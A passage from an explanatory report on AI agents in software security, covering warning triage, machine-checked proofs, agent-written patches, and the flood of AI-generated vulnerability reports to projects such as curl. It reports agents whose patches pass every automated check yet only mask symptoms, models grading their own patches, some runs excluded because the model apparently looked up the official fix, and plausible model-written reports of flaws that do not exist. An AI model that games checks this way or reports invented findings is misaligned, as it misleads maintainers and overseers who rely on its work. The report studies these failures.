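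Agents can sometimes dismiss false alarms without also dismissing many real flaws. On 50 warnings from C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and only one of 28 real flaws. Without an agent's tools, the same model dismissed only 8 of the false alarms. Most of the agent's advantage came from being able to move between files and take several steps. But the same model and agent dismissed 5 of 19 real flaws in the Java projects, so a team can't assume that a good result on one codebase will carry over to its own.

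Newer models still have this problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested ways of filtering warnings with GPT-5.5, and the filters that relied on the model's own judgement missed 27.5% to 45.0% of confirmed bugs. Their accuracy was still 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher than that of the more cautious method the paper proposes. Accuracy is a misleading measure when most warnings are false. If 10 warnings out of 100 are real, an agent that dismisses all 100 is right 90% of the time but misses every bug.

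The paper also explains why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one. An agent can confirm a bug by finding a single case in which it occurs, but to dismiss a warning it has to be right that no such case exists, and a plausible explanation can't establish that. The proposed system, EVIDENT, therefore uses the model to prepare the check rather than to give a verdict. The model picks out the relevant code and sets it up so that a conventional analysis tool can check every case within that small part of the program. EVIDENT recovered one confirmed vulnerability that both a model-based filter and human reviewers had missed.

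A filter can also hide flaws when it malfunctions. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the whole batch of warnings if the model's response is missing or garbled. This prevents a network error from silently deleting the warning about a vulnerability, though it leaves people with more to read.

It is also hard to tell whether a filter analyzes the code or simply follows the scanner. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that most tests of these combined systems measure only the final result, without separating how the model handles correct warnings from how it handles incorrect ones. More broadly, Nie and colleagues found that the 100 papers they reviewed often used evaluation methods too different to compare.

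### What a proof can show that an audit can't

A formal proof can rule out a certain kind of flaw in a program by showing mathematically that the program has a precisely stated property in every possible case. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

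Anthropic and Theorem started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. A fuzzer might try a billion inputs without finding a crash, but the next input could still cause one. They turned each test into a claim that the program will exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 tests.

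OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. That is too many for anyone to read, but readers don't have to trust Claude's reasoning because Rocq rejects any step that doesn't follow. This is a much stronger check than having another model review a finding. Within the stated conditions, the proofs rule out every crash of the kind they cover.

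Trying to prove that code is safe also exposes unsafe code. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude could not prove some programs safe at all, and Anthropic is publishing the unproven statements.

The proofs hold only under fairly narrow conditions. They cover only the parts of each library that the 239 tests exercise. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time, contains all its code in a single file, and runs on hardware that works correctly, so they don't cover faults that arise when any of this is untrue. The proofs are for versions compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few desktop computers or servers use. A version compiled for another processor consists of different instructions and needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's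 and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first end-to-end proof for a program on x86, which is harder to model but far more common.

A larger limitation is that a proof covers only the property being proved. Even if the library program is proven never to crash, any member might still be able to read a stranger's loans. Ruling that out requires a proof about who may see what. Claude did prove one richer property for Anthropic, that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard, but most software has no such standard to check against.

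Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went further and proved several security properties of the code library behind the encrypted messenger Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. That proof depends on about 26,000 unproved lines that describe the processor and define what "secure" means.

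People have to get those 26,000 lines right. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Both work for a company that sells this service, but their point applies to the library program. A proof that members can see only their own loans would be correct, but the program would still be wrong for a library that wants parents to see their children's loans.

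## Do the patches that agents write hold up?

A correct patch removes the cause of a flaw, closes every known route to it and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged. An agent can partly check its patch by rerunning the proof of concept, but an incorrect patch can still pass that test.

Suppose an agent adds a line to the library program's loans page that refuses any request for someone else's loans. This blocks the attack in the two-member test, but it also stops librarians from seeing members' loans. Members can still get each other's loans through the download button, because the agent changed the page and not the function that fetches the loans. If the project has no tests for either problem, the patch passes every automated check.

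### Patches that pass every test

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) measures how often this happens. The Georgia Tech group tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 63 crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge final, all caused by flaws planted in open-source projects. For each crash, the agent received the code, the input that caused the crash and the crash log, and had three attempts to fix the flaw. After each attempt, a script compiled the program, ran the project's tests and replayed the input, then returned any errors to the agent. The researchers reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand.

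The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), and the weakest fixed about 36 (57%). Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong, depending on the combination.

The most common fault was a change to normal behaviour, which the reviewers recorded for 55 of the 145 wrong patches. For example, several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but then made the function skip the rest of its work. In 38 patches, the agent treated the symptom, for instance by enlarging a block of memory instead of correcting the miscalculation that overran it. In 28, the new check was too weak. Some patches had more than one of these faults.

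Running several agents on the same flaw helped. Team Atlanta had another agent choose among the patches that passed the checks, and its choices were at least as good overall as the patches from the best single agent in the group. Three candidates were usually enough. This may work because a patch that only suppresses a crash looks worse beside one that fixes the cause.

These results date from February 2026, and patching has been improving quickly. On the same 63 crashes, a 2025 version of Claude Code fixed 33 (52%). The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations mean little.

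Ordinary programming has the same problem. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. The agents were from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback.

### A study of six complex flaws

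In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a much lower success rate in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix six flaws in well-known software, including Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. They chose flaws disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They also chose only flaws whose official fix involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

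Each model made 540 attempts per flaw. The agent worked in one of three modes, one of which did not let it build or run the code. It also received one of nine prompts for each flaw, which ranged from accurate guidance to a wrong diagnosis. Of the 6,480 attempts, the researchers excluded 400 in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080. On average, 26.0% of patches fixed the flaw without harming anything else. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

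Even when the guidance about the flaw and the fix was entirely correct, only 31% of patches were fully correct, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong.

More than a third of the patches that nominally fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous feature but left the feature in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered suspicious characters out of the user's input, when the correct fix was to replace the unsafe component that processed it. An attacker might find an input that gets past the filter. Counting such patches as failures would lower the 26% success rate.

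The grading was not very reliable. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, and the reported figures average their verdicts. When the models graded their own patches, they chose among five outcomes and matched human reviewers in 65.9% of the cases that people checked. They agreed with people more often, 87.7% of the time, on the simpler question of whether the patch had fixed the original flaw.

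flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, makes much of these errors. The official Linux fix that served as the answer key contained a small counting error, which the kernel's maintainers corrected soon afterwards. The models repeated it in 248 patches, and the grader noticed in only 24. For Chrome, the grader accepted many patches that had merely moved the flaw to another part of the code.

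But these errors made the models look better than they were. The grader misjudged 224 Linux patches. If it had counted all of them as fully correct, regrading them would lower the overall rate from 26% to about 22%. The paper also reports both problems, so "disinformation" is an unfair label.

### Which objections stand

Trail of Bits (2026) replied in September with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. The firm has an interest in the dispute because it runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, which makes one of the two models, and 1Password's paper criticises one of the programme's patches. 1Password had an interest too, since the study was the first from its new research lab.

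The strongest objection is that the average success rate depends heavily on which six flaws the researchers picked, since rates for individual flaws ranged from 3% to 60%. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of that average at about nine percentage points, so six other flaws of similar difficulty could easily have given an average of 17% or 35%. Simpler flaws would probably have given a higher average.

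The firm also objects that two of the nine prompts, covering 22% of the data, told the agent to apply the wrong fix. It is right that these trials don't belong in a headline figure, but they don't explain the low result. If 15% of those patches were correct, leaving them out raises the average only from 26% to about 29%. The trials are worth reporting separately because real bug reports sometimes contain a wrong diagnosis.

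The agent could not run any code in 36% of the trials, which is a more serious handicap because testing is much of what separates an agent from a bare model. In the trials that allowed testing and had no instruction to apply the wrong fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. The firm acknowledges that blocking the exploit doesn't make a patch a complete repair. The faulty library patch would also count as a success by this measure, so the 86% can't replace the 26%.

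Another good objection is that the instructions conflicted with the grading. Agents with a working exploit were told to stop once their patch blocked it, but the grader also checked for other ways to reach the flaw. Some failures therefore came from agents following their instructions. A team that gives its agents the same stopping rule can expect similarly incomplete fixes.

Both models ran at their default effort settings, and neither side has shown how much a higher setting would help. 1Password revised its account in October and accepted that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce.

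The 26% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents can fix ordinary flaws. The study is better evidence about complex flaws. Most attempts to fix those failed even when the agent had accurate guidance, though in some of those attempts the agent had no way to test its work.

### How often people get fixes wrong

The 1Password study does not compare agents' patches with human ones, but Trail of Bits' consulting work offers a partial comparison. After an audit, the firm checks whether its client's fixes work. Clients submitted first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities between 2024 and 2026, and 283 of them (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. These developers knew the software, had a detailed report and expected a review, so the failure rate elsewhere may be higher.

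Comparing this 12.5% with 1Password's 53.9% doesn't show that people are four times as reliable as agents. The audits covered flaws of all kinds, while 1Password selected difficult ones. The consulting figure also measures only whether a fix resolved the reported problem, not whether it broke something else. Some of the clients' developers may also have used agents.

A flaw in the web server freenginx allows a direct comparison between an agent's patch and a maintainer's. The server could discard a piece of code that it still needed. An agent working under a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that missed one route to the flaw and could crash the server when a request timed out. The maintainer rejected it and wrote a fix that closed every route but introduced the same crash. The agent and the maintainer had both fixed the reported problem without considering what would happen when the server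 later cleaned up after a request.

### What happened to Patch the Planet's patches

Patch the Planet is better evidence of how agents perform when experts direct them. By 14 September 2026, maintainers had decided on 186 of the programme's submissions and accepted 126 (68%). Trail of Bits saw no security-related change to its proposed fix in 91 of the accepted submissions, or about half of all those decided.

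Maintainers closed the other 60, but explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds. In 36 cases, other work replaced the submission or the maintainers redid the fix. Some of those 36 may have been replaced because they were wrong, so probably more than four of the patches were faulty.

Acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is right either. Trail of Bits later reviewed more than 130 accepted submissions by its engineers and confirmed 21 regressions, or new defects in something that used to work. That is about one for every six submissions, even though both an engineer and a maintainer had checked them. Sixteen of the regressions affected how the software functioned, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower.

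The firm reports that none of them broke a security protection. This may depend on the definition of a protection, because its September post describes a patch to a cryptographic library that let altered data skip a check when someone retried an operation. The firm considered none of the defects it had found by then exploitable.

In October, Trail of Bits released two plugins (installable packages of skills) based on these mistakes and on thousands of its engineers' sessions with agents. The first, patching-bugs, runs the same test on three versions of the program. The flaw must appear in the original, disappear with the patch and return when the agent removes the patch. The last run helps rule out other reasons for the flaw's disappearance, such as a change in the test environment.

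The plugin also directs the agent to restore the security rule that the flaw broke. For the library, the rule might be that only a member and the librarians may see that member's loans. An agent that starts from this rule is more likely to fix the function that both the page and the download button use, without changing librarians' access.

The second plugin, regression-hunt, looks for new defects. It traces the changed code to features users can reach and tries to reproduce each suspected problem on a running copy of the software. A fresh agent then repeats the test, and another judges whether the evidence meets a written definition of a regression.

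Trail of Bits found that regression-hunt produced 25% fewer false alarms than a plain request to review a change for regressions (95% confidence interval: 14% to 38%), but left some known regressions unconfirmed. The firm tested it on the 21 regressions from its own review, which had also informed the plugin's design, so regression-hunt may do worse on new patches. There is no evaluation of patching-bugs yet.

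### Fixes in everyday use

Companies that use agents to patch software in large numbers mostly publish how many fixes they make. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an early patching agent, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. Without the number of patches that failed, this count shows only that agents could write acceptable fixes for real software.

The number of fixes has since grown. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. Agents drafted candidate fixes for most of the vulnerabilities, another agent chose among them, and others wrote tests before a developer reviewed the result. Google did not publish how many of the fixes failed or caused new problems. OpenAI's *Defense Factory Playbook* (2026) reports that agents at the financial-technology company Ramp fixed about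 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the changes.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that the company rolled back 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, a system for continuously finding and fixing flaws in its own services. Agents wrote all the patches and tested them against running services, and people reviewed the consequential changes.

The post does not give the number of fixes, so 0.53% could mean one rollback in 189 or dozens in several thousand. More importantly, companies usually roll back a change because it caused visible trouble. A patch that leaves the library's download button open causes none, so nobody would roll it back. OpenAI also found that some accepted patches had not reached all of its machines, and began retesting fixes after deployment.

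### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | Flaws | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Six with complex fixes | The flaw is gone and nothing else is worse, as judged by models | 26% |
| Trail of Bits, Patch the Planet | Real flaws in open-source projects | The maintainer accepts the submission | 68% |
| Team Atlanta, best combinations | 63 planted flaws that cause crashes | The flaw is gone and nothing else is worse, as judged by people | About 71% |
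| Trail of Bits, reanalysis of 1Password's data | The same six, without the trials it considered unfair | The supplied exploit no longer works | 86% |
| Trail of Bits, clients' own fixes | 2,265 audit findings | The first fix resolves the reported problem | 87.5% |
| OpenAI | Flaws in its own services | The company does not roll back the fix | 99.5% |

1Password and Team Atlanta defined success similarly, so differences in the flaws and in the agents' working conditions probably explain most of the gap between their results. Even the flaw that 1Password's agents patched most often had a success rate of 60%, below the best result on Team Atlanta's crashes. Team Atlanta's agents also always had a test to run and learned from the errors it returned.

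Most of the other differences could arise even if the patches were equally good. In a batch of 100 patches, 90 might block the supplied exploit, 70 might close every route to the flaw, and 55 might also leave everything else working. The company might roll back only one, because it caused an outage. The success rate would then be 90%, 70%, 55% or 99%, depending on the measure.

Human review raises the rate further by removing bad patches before anyone counts them. If an agent gets 60 out of 100 patches right, and reviewers accept all 60 but reject 30 of the 40 wrong ones, then 86% of the accepted patches are right, even though the agent hasn't improved. This is a good reason to require a person to review every fix, as Cloudflare does, but it also means that results from supervised programmes don't show what would happen without the reviewers.

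Those reviewers are likely to be the main expense. Attempts in the 1Password study cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, which includes automated validation but not the work of confirming that a patch closes the flaw completely and preserves the program's intended behaviour.

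## What happens to the reports they produce?

A finding makes software safer only once someone fixes the flaw. A company like Cloudflare that audits its own code sends the finding to an engineer whose job includes fixing it. Outsiders who audit an open-source project send theirs to a maintainer who doesn't know them and has to check the claim before doing anything else. Agents have made reports easy to produce, but a person still has to spend time assessing each one.

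### How curl's problem changed

The best-documented case is curl, the program and library for transferring data. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. A small team handles security reports. As Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*, the team first decides whether a report describes a vulnerability. If the risk is negligible, the team treats the problem as an ordinary bug. Otherwise it rates the flaw as low, medium, high or critical.

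Most of the vulnerability reports curl received in 2025 were wrong. Lbath and colleagues put the confirmed share at about 5%. People submitted plausible reports, written by language models, of flaws that didn't exist. curl paid a bounty for real vulnerabilities, so people had a reason to submit false reports and risked little by doing so.

Other people were already using AI tools in ways that helped curl. Stenberg's newsletter of 17 October 2025 says the team worked through 809 possible issues from two tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems, leading to roughly 120 fixes, and the people who produced the lists kept working with the project.

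Stenberg ended the bounty, which had run since 2019, on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also moved its security reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, but found GitHub poorly suited to handling them and returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

By then the invented flaws had nearly disappeared. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI reports began. Another 43% or so described ordinary bugs, as Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. About four in ten described neither, so the reports were high quality only in comparison with those from a very bad year.

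Reports still tend to be far too long, and models are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Stenberg adds that human reporters are bad at this too. Maintainers can also find it difficult. In an April newsletter, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability and then reclassifying it as just a bug the same afternoon.

The improvement is more likely due to better models than to the end of the bounty. When Stenberg asked other maintainers, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Wireshark, told him they were seeing the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all dropped a bounty that winter. The poll was informal, and maintainers who had seen no change may not have answered.

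Good reports were harder to handle than bad ones. The team can simply close a false report, but a true one needs a fix, a test and often a public advisory. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a May post in which Stenberg said the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg also wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports, except from customers with a support contract, so that the maintainers could rest, though Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would probably stay active.

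Most of the flaws were minor. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any earlier release. Fourteen were low severity and four were medium. In April, Stenberg forecast about 50 vulnerabilities for the year. He raised the forecast to more than 70 in June, and by November the team had confirmed 81.

In September, though, Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release up by two weeks. Stenberg's announcement of that release lists 21 less serious vulnerabilities alongside this flaw and mentions only two other high-rated flaws since 2021. The team can't skip the minor reports because it has to read them all to find the rare serious ones.

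### The growth in CVE records

The increase in reports also shows in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled in 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

The share rated critical or high also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026, and it still rose when the researchers compared the same issuing organisations and the same types of flaw. curl's long run of minor flaws is therefore not typical. Years of audits and fuzzing had probably already removed many of the worse flaws from its code.

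Records that list an AI system as finder increased from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, but they make up only 2.4 to 2.8% of each quarter's records. This is a lower bound on AI's share, because most records don't list a tool, and only 43% of the 2026 records list a finder of any kind.

curl shows how large the gap could be. Stenberg wrote in October that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, but reporters rarely say which tool they used. He judges this mainly from the length and wording, so some reporters may have found the flaw themselves and used a model only to write it up.

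The evidence doesn't support crediting AI with the whole rise in CVE records. Records that name an AI finder account for only about 4% of the increase, and nobody has established what caused the rest. The total also depends on what people choose to record. In November, curl's team decided that 36 of 45 claimed vulnerabilities were ordinary bugs. A project with a lower threshold could have issued dozens of CVE records for the same findings. Two-thirds of the worldwide increase came from six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft), so a few organisations could change the total considerably by changing their practices.

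AI probably explains a good part of the growth in vulnerability records. Records that vendors and projects issue for their own software grew at most 1.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, then 2.8-fold in 2026. Records from third parties, such as bounty programmes, grew only 1.6-fold in 2026. Vendors and projects had their source code all along, so the sudden change suggests they gained a much better way of searching it. But we can't tell from the timing how much of the growth is due to AI.

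### Which reports get fixed

Lbath and colleagues also compared how many reports led to a fix when the finder was outside the project:

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Patch the Planet, November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm, November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

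They class Big Sleep's reports as curated and the others as bulk. The pattern predates language models. Maintainers fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Google Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021, but only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automatic fuzzing system for the Linux kernel, within 90 days.

A low fix rate for bulk reports doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers ignore them, because the programmes differ in several other ways, including the age of their reports. If every maintainer took exactly 100 days to fix a flaw, a programme that had sent reports at a steady pace over 200 days would have a fix rate of 50%, even though nobody had ignored a report, because half the reports would be less than 100 days old. Anthropic logged some findings in its public ledger on 31 October, reported them almost immediately, and counted them as unfixed two days later.

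Severity also affects which reports get fixed. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), six outside firms review findings before they go to maintainers, giving priority to those rated critical or high. A maintainer with limited time will probably fix those first. The direct reports skip this review, and some will be false and so never be fixed. Some also go to maintainers who asked for the unchecked list and may expect to discard much of it. Review probably does make a fix more likely, but the fix rates of 25% and 5% don't show that it makes one five times as likely.

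Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects, some of which may have only one part-time maintainer. Big Sleep has sent outside maintainers only 87 reports, few enough for its team to follow up on each one.

A low rate can also mean that the sender hasn't finished its part of the work. Trail of Bits' programme page, which gives a slightly smaller count, lists 2,055 issues from Patch the Planet. The programme had written patches for 679 of them, and projects had merged 472 of those patches, or 70%. The other two-thirds of the issues had no patch yet, so writing fixes was a larger obstacle than getting maintainers to accept them.

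Anthropic has a similar queue. By 2 November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only about 1,900 had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic blames limited capacity for many of the others. Maintainers had replied to 71% of all the reports Anthropic sent, including the direct ones, and had fixed 12%. Most maintainers are evidently reading the reports, though a reply may only acknowledge receipt.

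### Whether fixes have become slower

The large increase in reports has not clearly lengthened the time vendors take to fix flaws. Lbath and colleagues examined a sample of 1,417 advisories from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each one. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It was 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure is based on 28 cases from six weeks.

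This is weak reassurance. The median covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so a growing number of unfixed ones would not affect it. Vendors facing a 120-day deadline may also time their fixes to meet it. No advisory in the sample credits an AI system, so the figures suggest that the influx of reports hasn't slowed other fixes at these vendors, but they don't measure how quickly anyone fixes flaws found by AI.

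In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, a little faster than in earlier years. For the outside reports that named an AI finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Google can assign far more people to Chrome than most open-source projects have, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly those projects fix bugs. The figures also don't cover the time from disclosure to the first attack.

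### Sending fixes and proof with the report

One response is for the finder to do more of the maintainer's work. In Patch the Planet, an engineer from Trail of Bits spends a week on each project. The engineer first asks the maintainers what earlier audits covered and what worries them, then finds and checks flaws and submits patches. Trail of Bits reported that the programme proposed 64 changes to 19 projects in its first week, and that the projects had already merged 37 of them. Some of the work had little to do with individual flaws. At python.org, for example, the engineers added an automatic check for security mistakes in the project's build process and fixed everything it flagged.

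Maintainers quoted on the programme's page are enthusiastic, though Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish. One writes that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model" of the project. Results vary. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 12 June 2026 that the week on curl produced 22 issues, of which the team confirmed one as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

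This approach also takes a lot of resources. By early November, Patch the Planet was covering 72 codebases, about a tenth as many as Anthropic had sent reports to.

A patch is somewhat useful even without an engineer behind it. Stenberg asks reporters to include one because a fix that gets 80% of the way shows the team what the problem is. The team still has to review it, because many agent-written patches pass their tests but are still wrong.

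According to Lbath and colleagues, two bounty programmes, Google's for open-source software and GitHub's, now require proof with each report, but nobody has measured the effect. A working test is good protection against invented flaws. But curl no longer receives many reports of invented flaws, and agents now produce such tests so easily that Stenberg says it takes "just a prompt or two". Cloudflare found that a passing test also doesn't prove that anyone is harmed, and curl's team now spends its time deciding whether a reported flaw does harm.

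Stenberg also wants a person to write the first paragraph of every report, briefly explaining what is wrong and what harm it does. This is harder to automate than his other request. He argues that reporters who can't write that paragraph don't understand the flaw well enough to report it.

Lbath and colleagues suggest that bounty programmes should pay more for reviews and patches than for further findings. No one has tested this, but it makes sense if people who can check and fix flaws are now scarcer than people who can find them.

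### Removing duplicates

When many people run similar models on the same code, they repeatedly report the same flaw to the maintainer. Trail of Bits considers these duplicates the easiest part of the flood of reports to deal with. Even a simple AI tool does well at comparing a new report with the open ones, especially if it compares the lines of code identified as the cause in each report. The firm doesn't say how often such a tool wrongly merges reports of two different flaws, which could leave one of them unfixed.

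Finders can also submit duplicates of their own reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its total of reported findings fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many duplicated its own earlier findings. Maintainers had already received the duplicates by then.

When more than one finder reports the same flaw, it is also harder to tell whose report led to the fix. VulnCheck found several entries in Anthropic's ledger where the patch seemed to predate the report. For example, the company AISLE had supplied a fix for a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

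### Scanning by invitation

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that periodically scans the code of projects that apply to join and sends them the results. It is modeled on OSS-Fuzz, Google's long-running service that fuzzes open-source projects whose maintainers have signed up. Lbath and colleagues found that projects fixed 71% of OSS-Fuzz's reported bugs within 90 days. No comparable figure exists yet for OSS Scanner, and most of its findings will be harder to judge than a crash found by fuzzing.

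curl joined at the end of October, and on 5 November a single email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg filed the 45 one by one over several days to spare the team. Its first verdicts were:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Forty-one of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. That share is below the 2026 average for curl's reports, partly because the team had recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability. Unlike the models that rate everything as critical, Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of the findings as low and one as medium, though the team thought even these ratings were too high. The one report that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have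 introduced the flaw it warned about.

Many of the reports came with suggested patches. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote his account. He noted that most of the reported problems were theoretical ones that no user had ever run into. If later batches are as trivial, curl may leave the service.

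That would be a difficult decision, because the same scanner found September's serious flaw. An invitation lets maintainers choose whether to receive reports, but curl's experience suggests that they also need a way to limit how many arrive at once and to set a minimum severity.

### Less secrecy for minor flaws

On 26 October 2026, curl stopped keeping most reports private. Reporters must now file low- and medium-severity flaws in the project's public issue tracker, and only high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

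Stenberg says overload is the only reason for the change. Each report takes as much work as before, but when it is public, more people can help judge it and check the fix. He also noticed that as soon as curl announced a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers fed them to their models to look for similar mistakes and gaps in the fixes. He would prefer that they do this before the release.

The policy puts curl's users at risk, since attackers can read about a flaw before a release fixes it. Stenberg acknowledges this and limits the policy to flaws he considers "not terrible". A reporter might also post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but in his experience reporters almost never understate what they have found.

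Dismissing the minor reports would not work, because a reporter can appeal. One appealed in February, after curl refused to issue a CVE record for a bug it had already fixed. MITRE, which handles such disputes, asked the team three times to explain itself before deciding in curl's favour in late June.

Anthropic says it considers how busy maintainers already are when it contacts them. It also publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic had recorded them earlier.

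The Linux kernel's maintainers go further than curl by asking people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues. This is presumably because someone else with a similar model could find it too. In a case from October that supports their policy, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. If such duplicate discoveries become common, waiting 90 days to publish will protect users less, but publishing early will still expose everyone who doesn't yet have a fix.

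## How much skill does it now take to find a flaw?

Agents can find flaws in real software with nobody steering them, so a person with little training might be able to use one to do the same. Whether that is true depends on what "finding a flaw" means, because the phrase covers four skills that people often run together:

- choosing a target, meaning a program, and a part of it, that is worth searching
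- finding a candidate, meaning something that looks wrong
- proving and judging it, which means showing that the flaw is real and deciding how much it matters
- turning it into a working attack

To find the flaw in the library program, someone first has to think of looking at library software, and then at the pages that show members' records. Noticing that the loans page is missing a check requires reading some code. The test with two made-up members proves that the check is missing, but it takes knowledge of libraries to judge that librarians, but not other members, may see a member's loans. An attacker would then have to find libraries that run the program and collect their members' records without anyone noticing, which has little to do with the flaw itself.

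A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so even if many more people can now find candidate flaws, it doesn't follow that many more can carry out an attack.

### A reporter's first vulnerability

In November 2026 a reporter with no coding experience at the security news site CyberScoop described finding a vulnerability in six hours with two free models (Otto, 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). The flaw was in a WordPress plugin, installed on more than 40,000 websites, that lets administrators edit files and run code from their browser. It was a cross-site request forgery, meaning an attacker could trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes the administrator didn't want.

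Otto reported the flaw privately to Patchstack, a WordPress security company, which confirmed it within about a day. The flaw then received a CVE record. CyberScoop calls the flaw critical in its summary of the article, though Otto doubts that it will become another php2shell, the PHP flaw that attackers tried to exploit in October.

He had a lot of help from AI. Before he had looked at any code, one of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested targeting software that competent people actively maintain but that is complex enough to hide a mistake, and recommended plugins that handle files. He then used AI to work through the code and explain technical terms as they came up.

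Otto also brought some knowledge from covering security for a living. He already wanted to avoid abandoned software, where a discovery would help nobody, and Linux distributions, which thousands of researchers examine. He knew that attackers had exploited similar file-handling software on a large scale. The models did most of the work of finding a candidate, but he and the model chose the target together. Patchstack made the final judgement, and Otto did not have to attack anyone's site.

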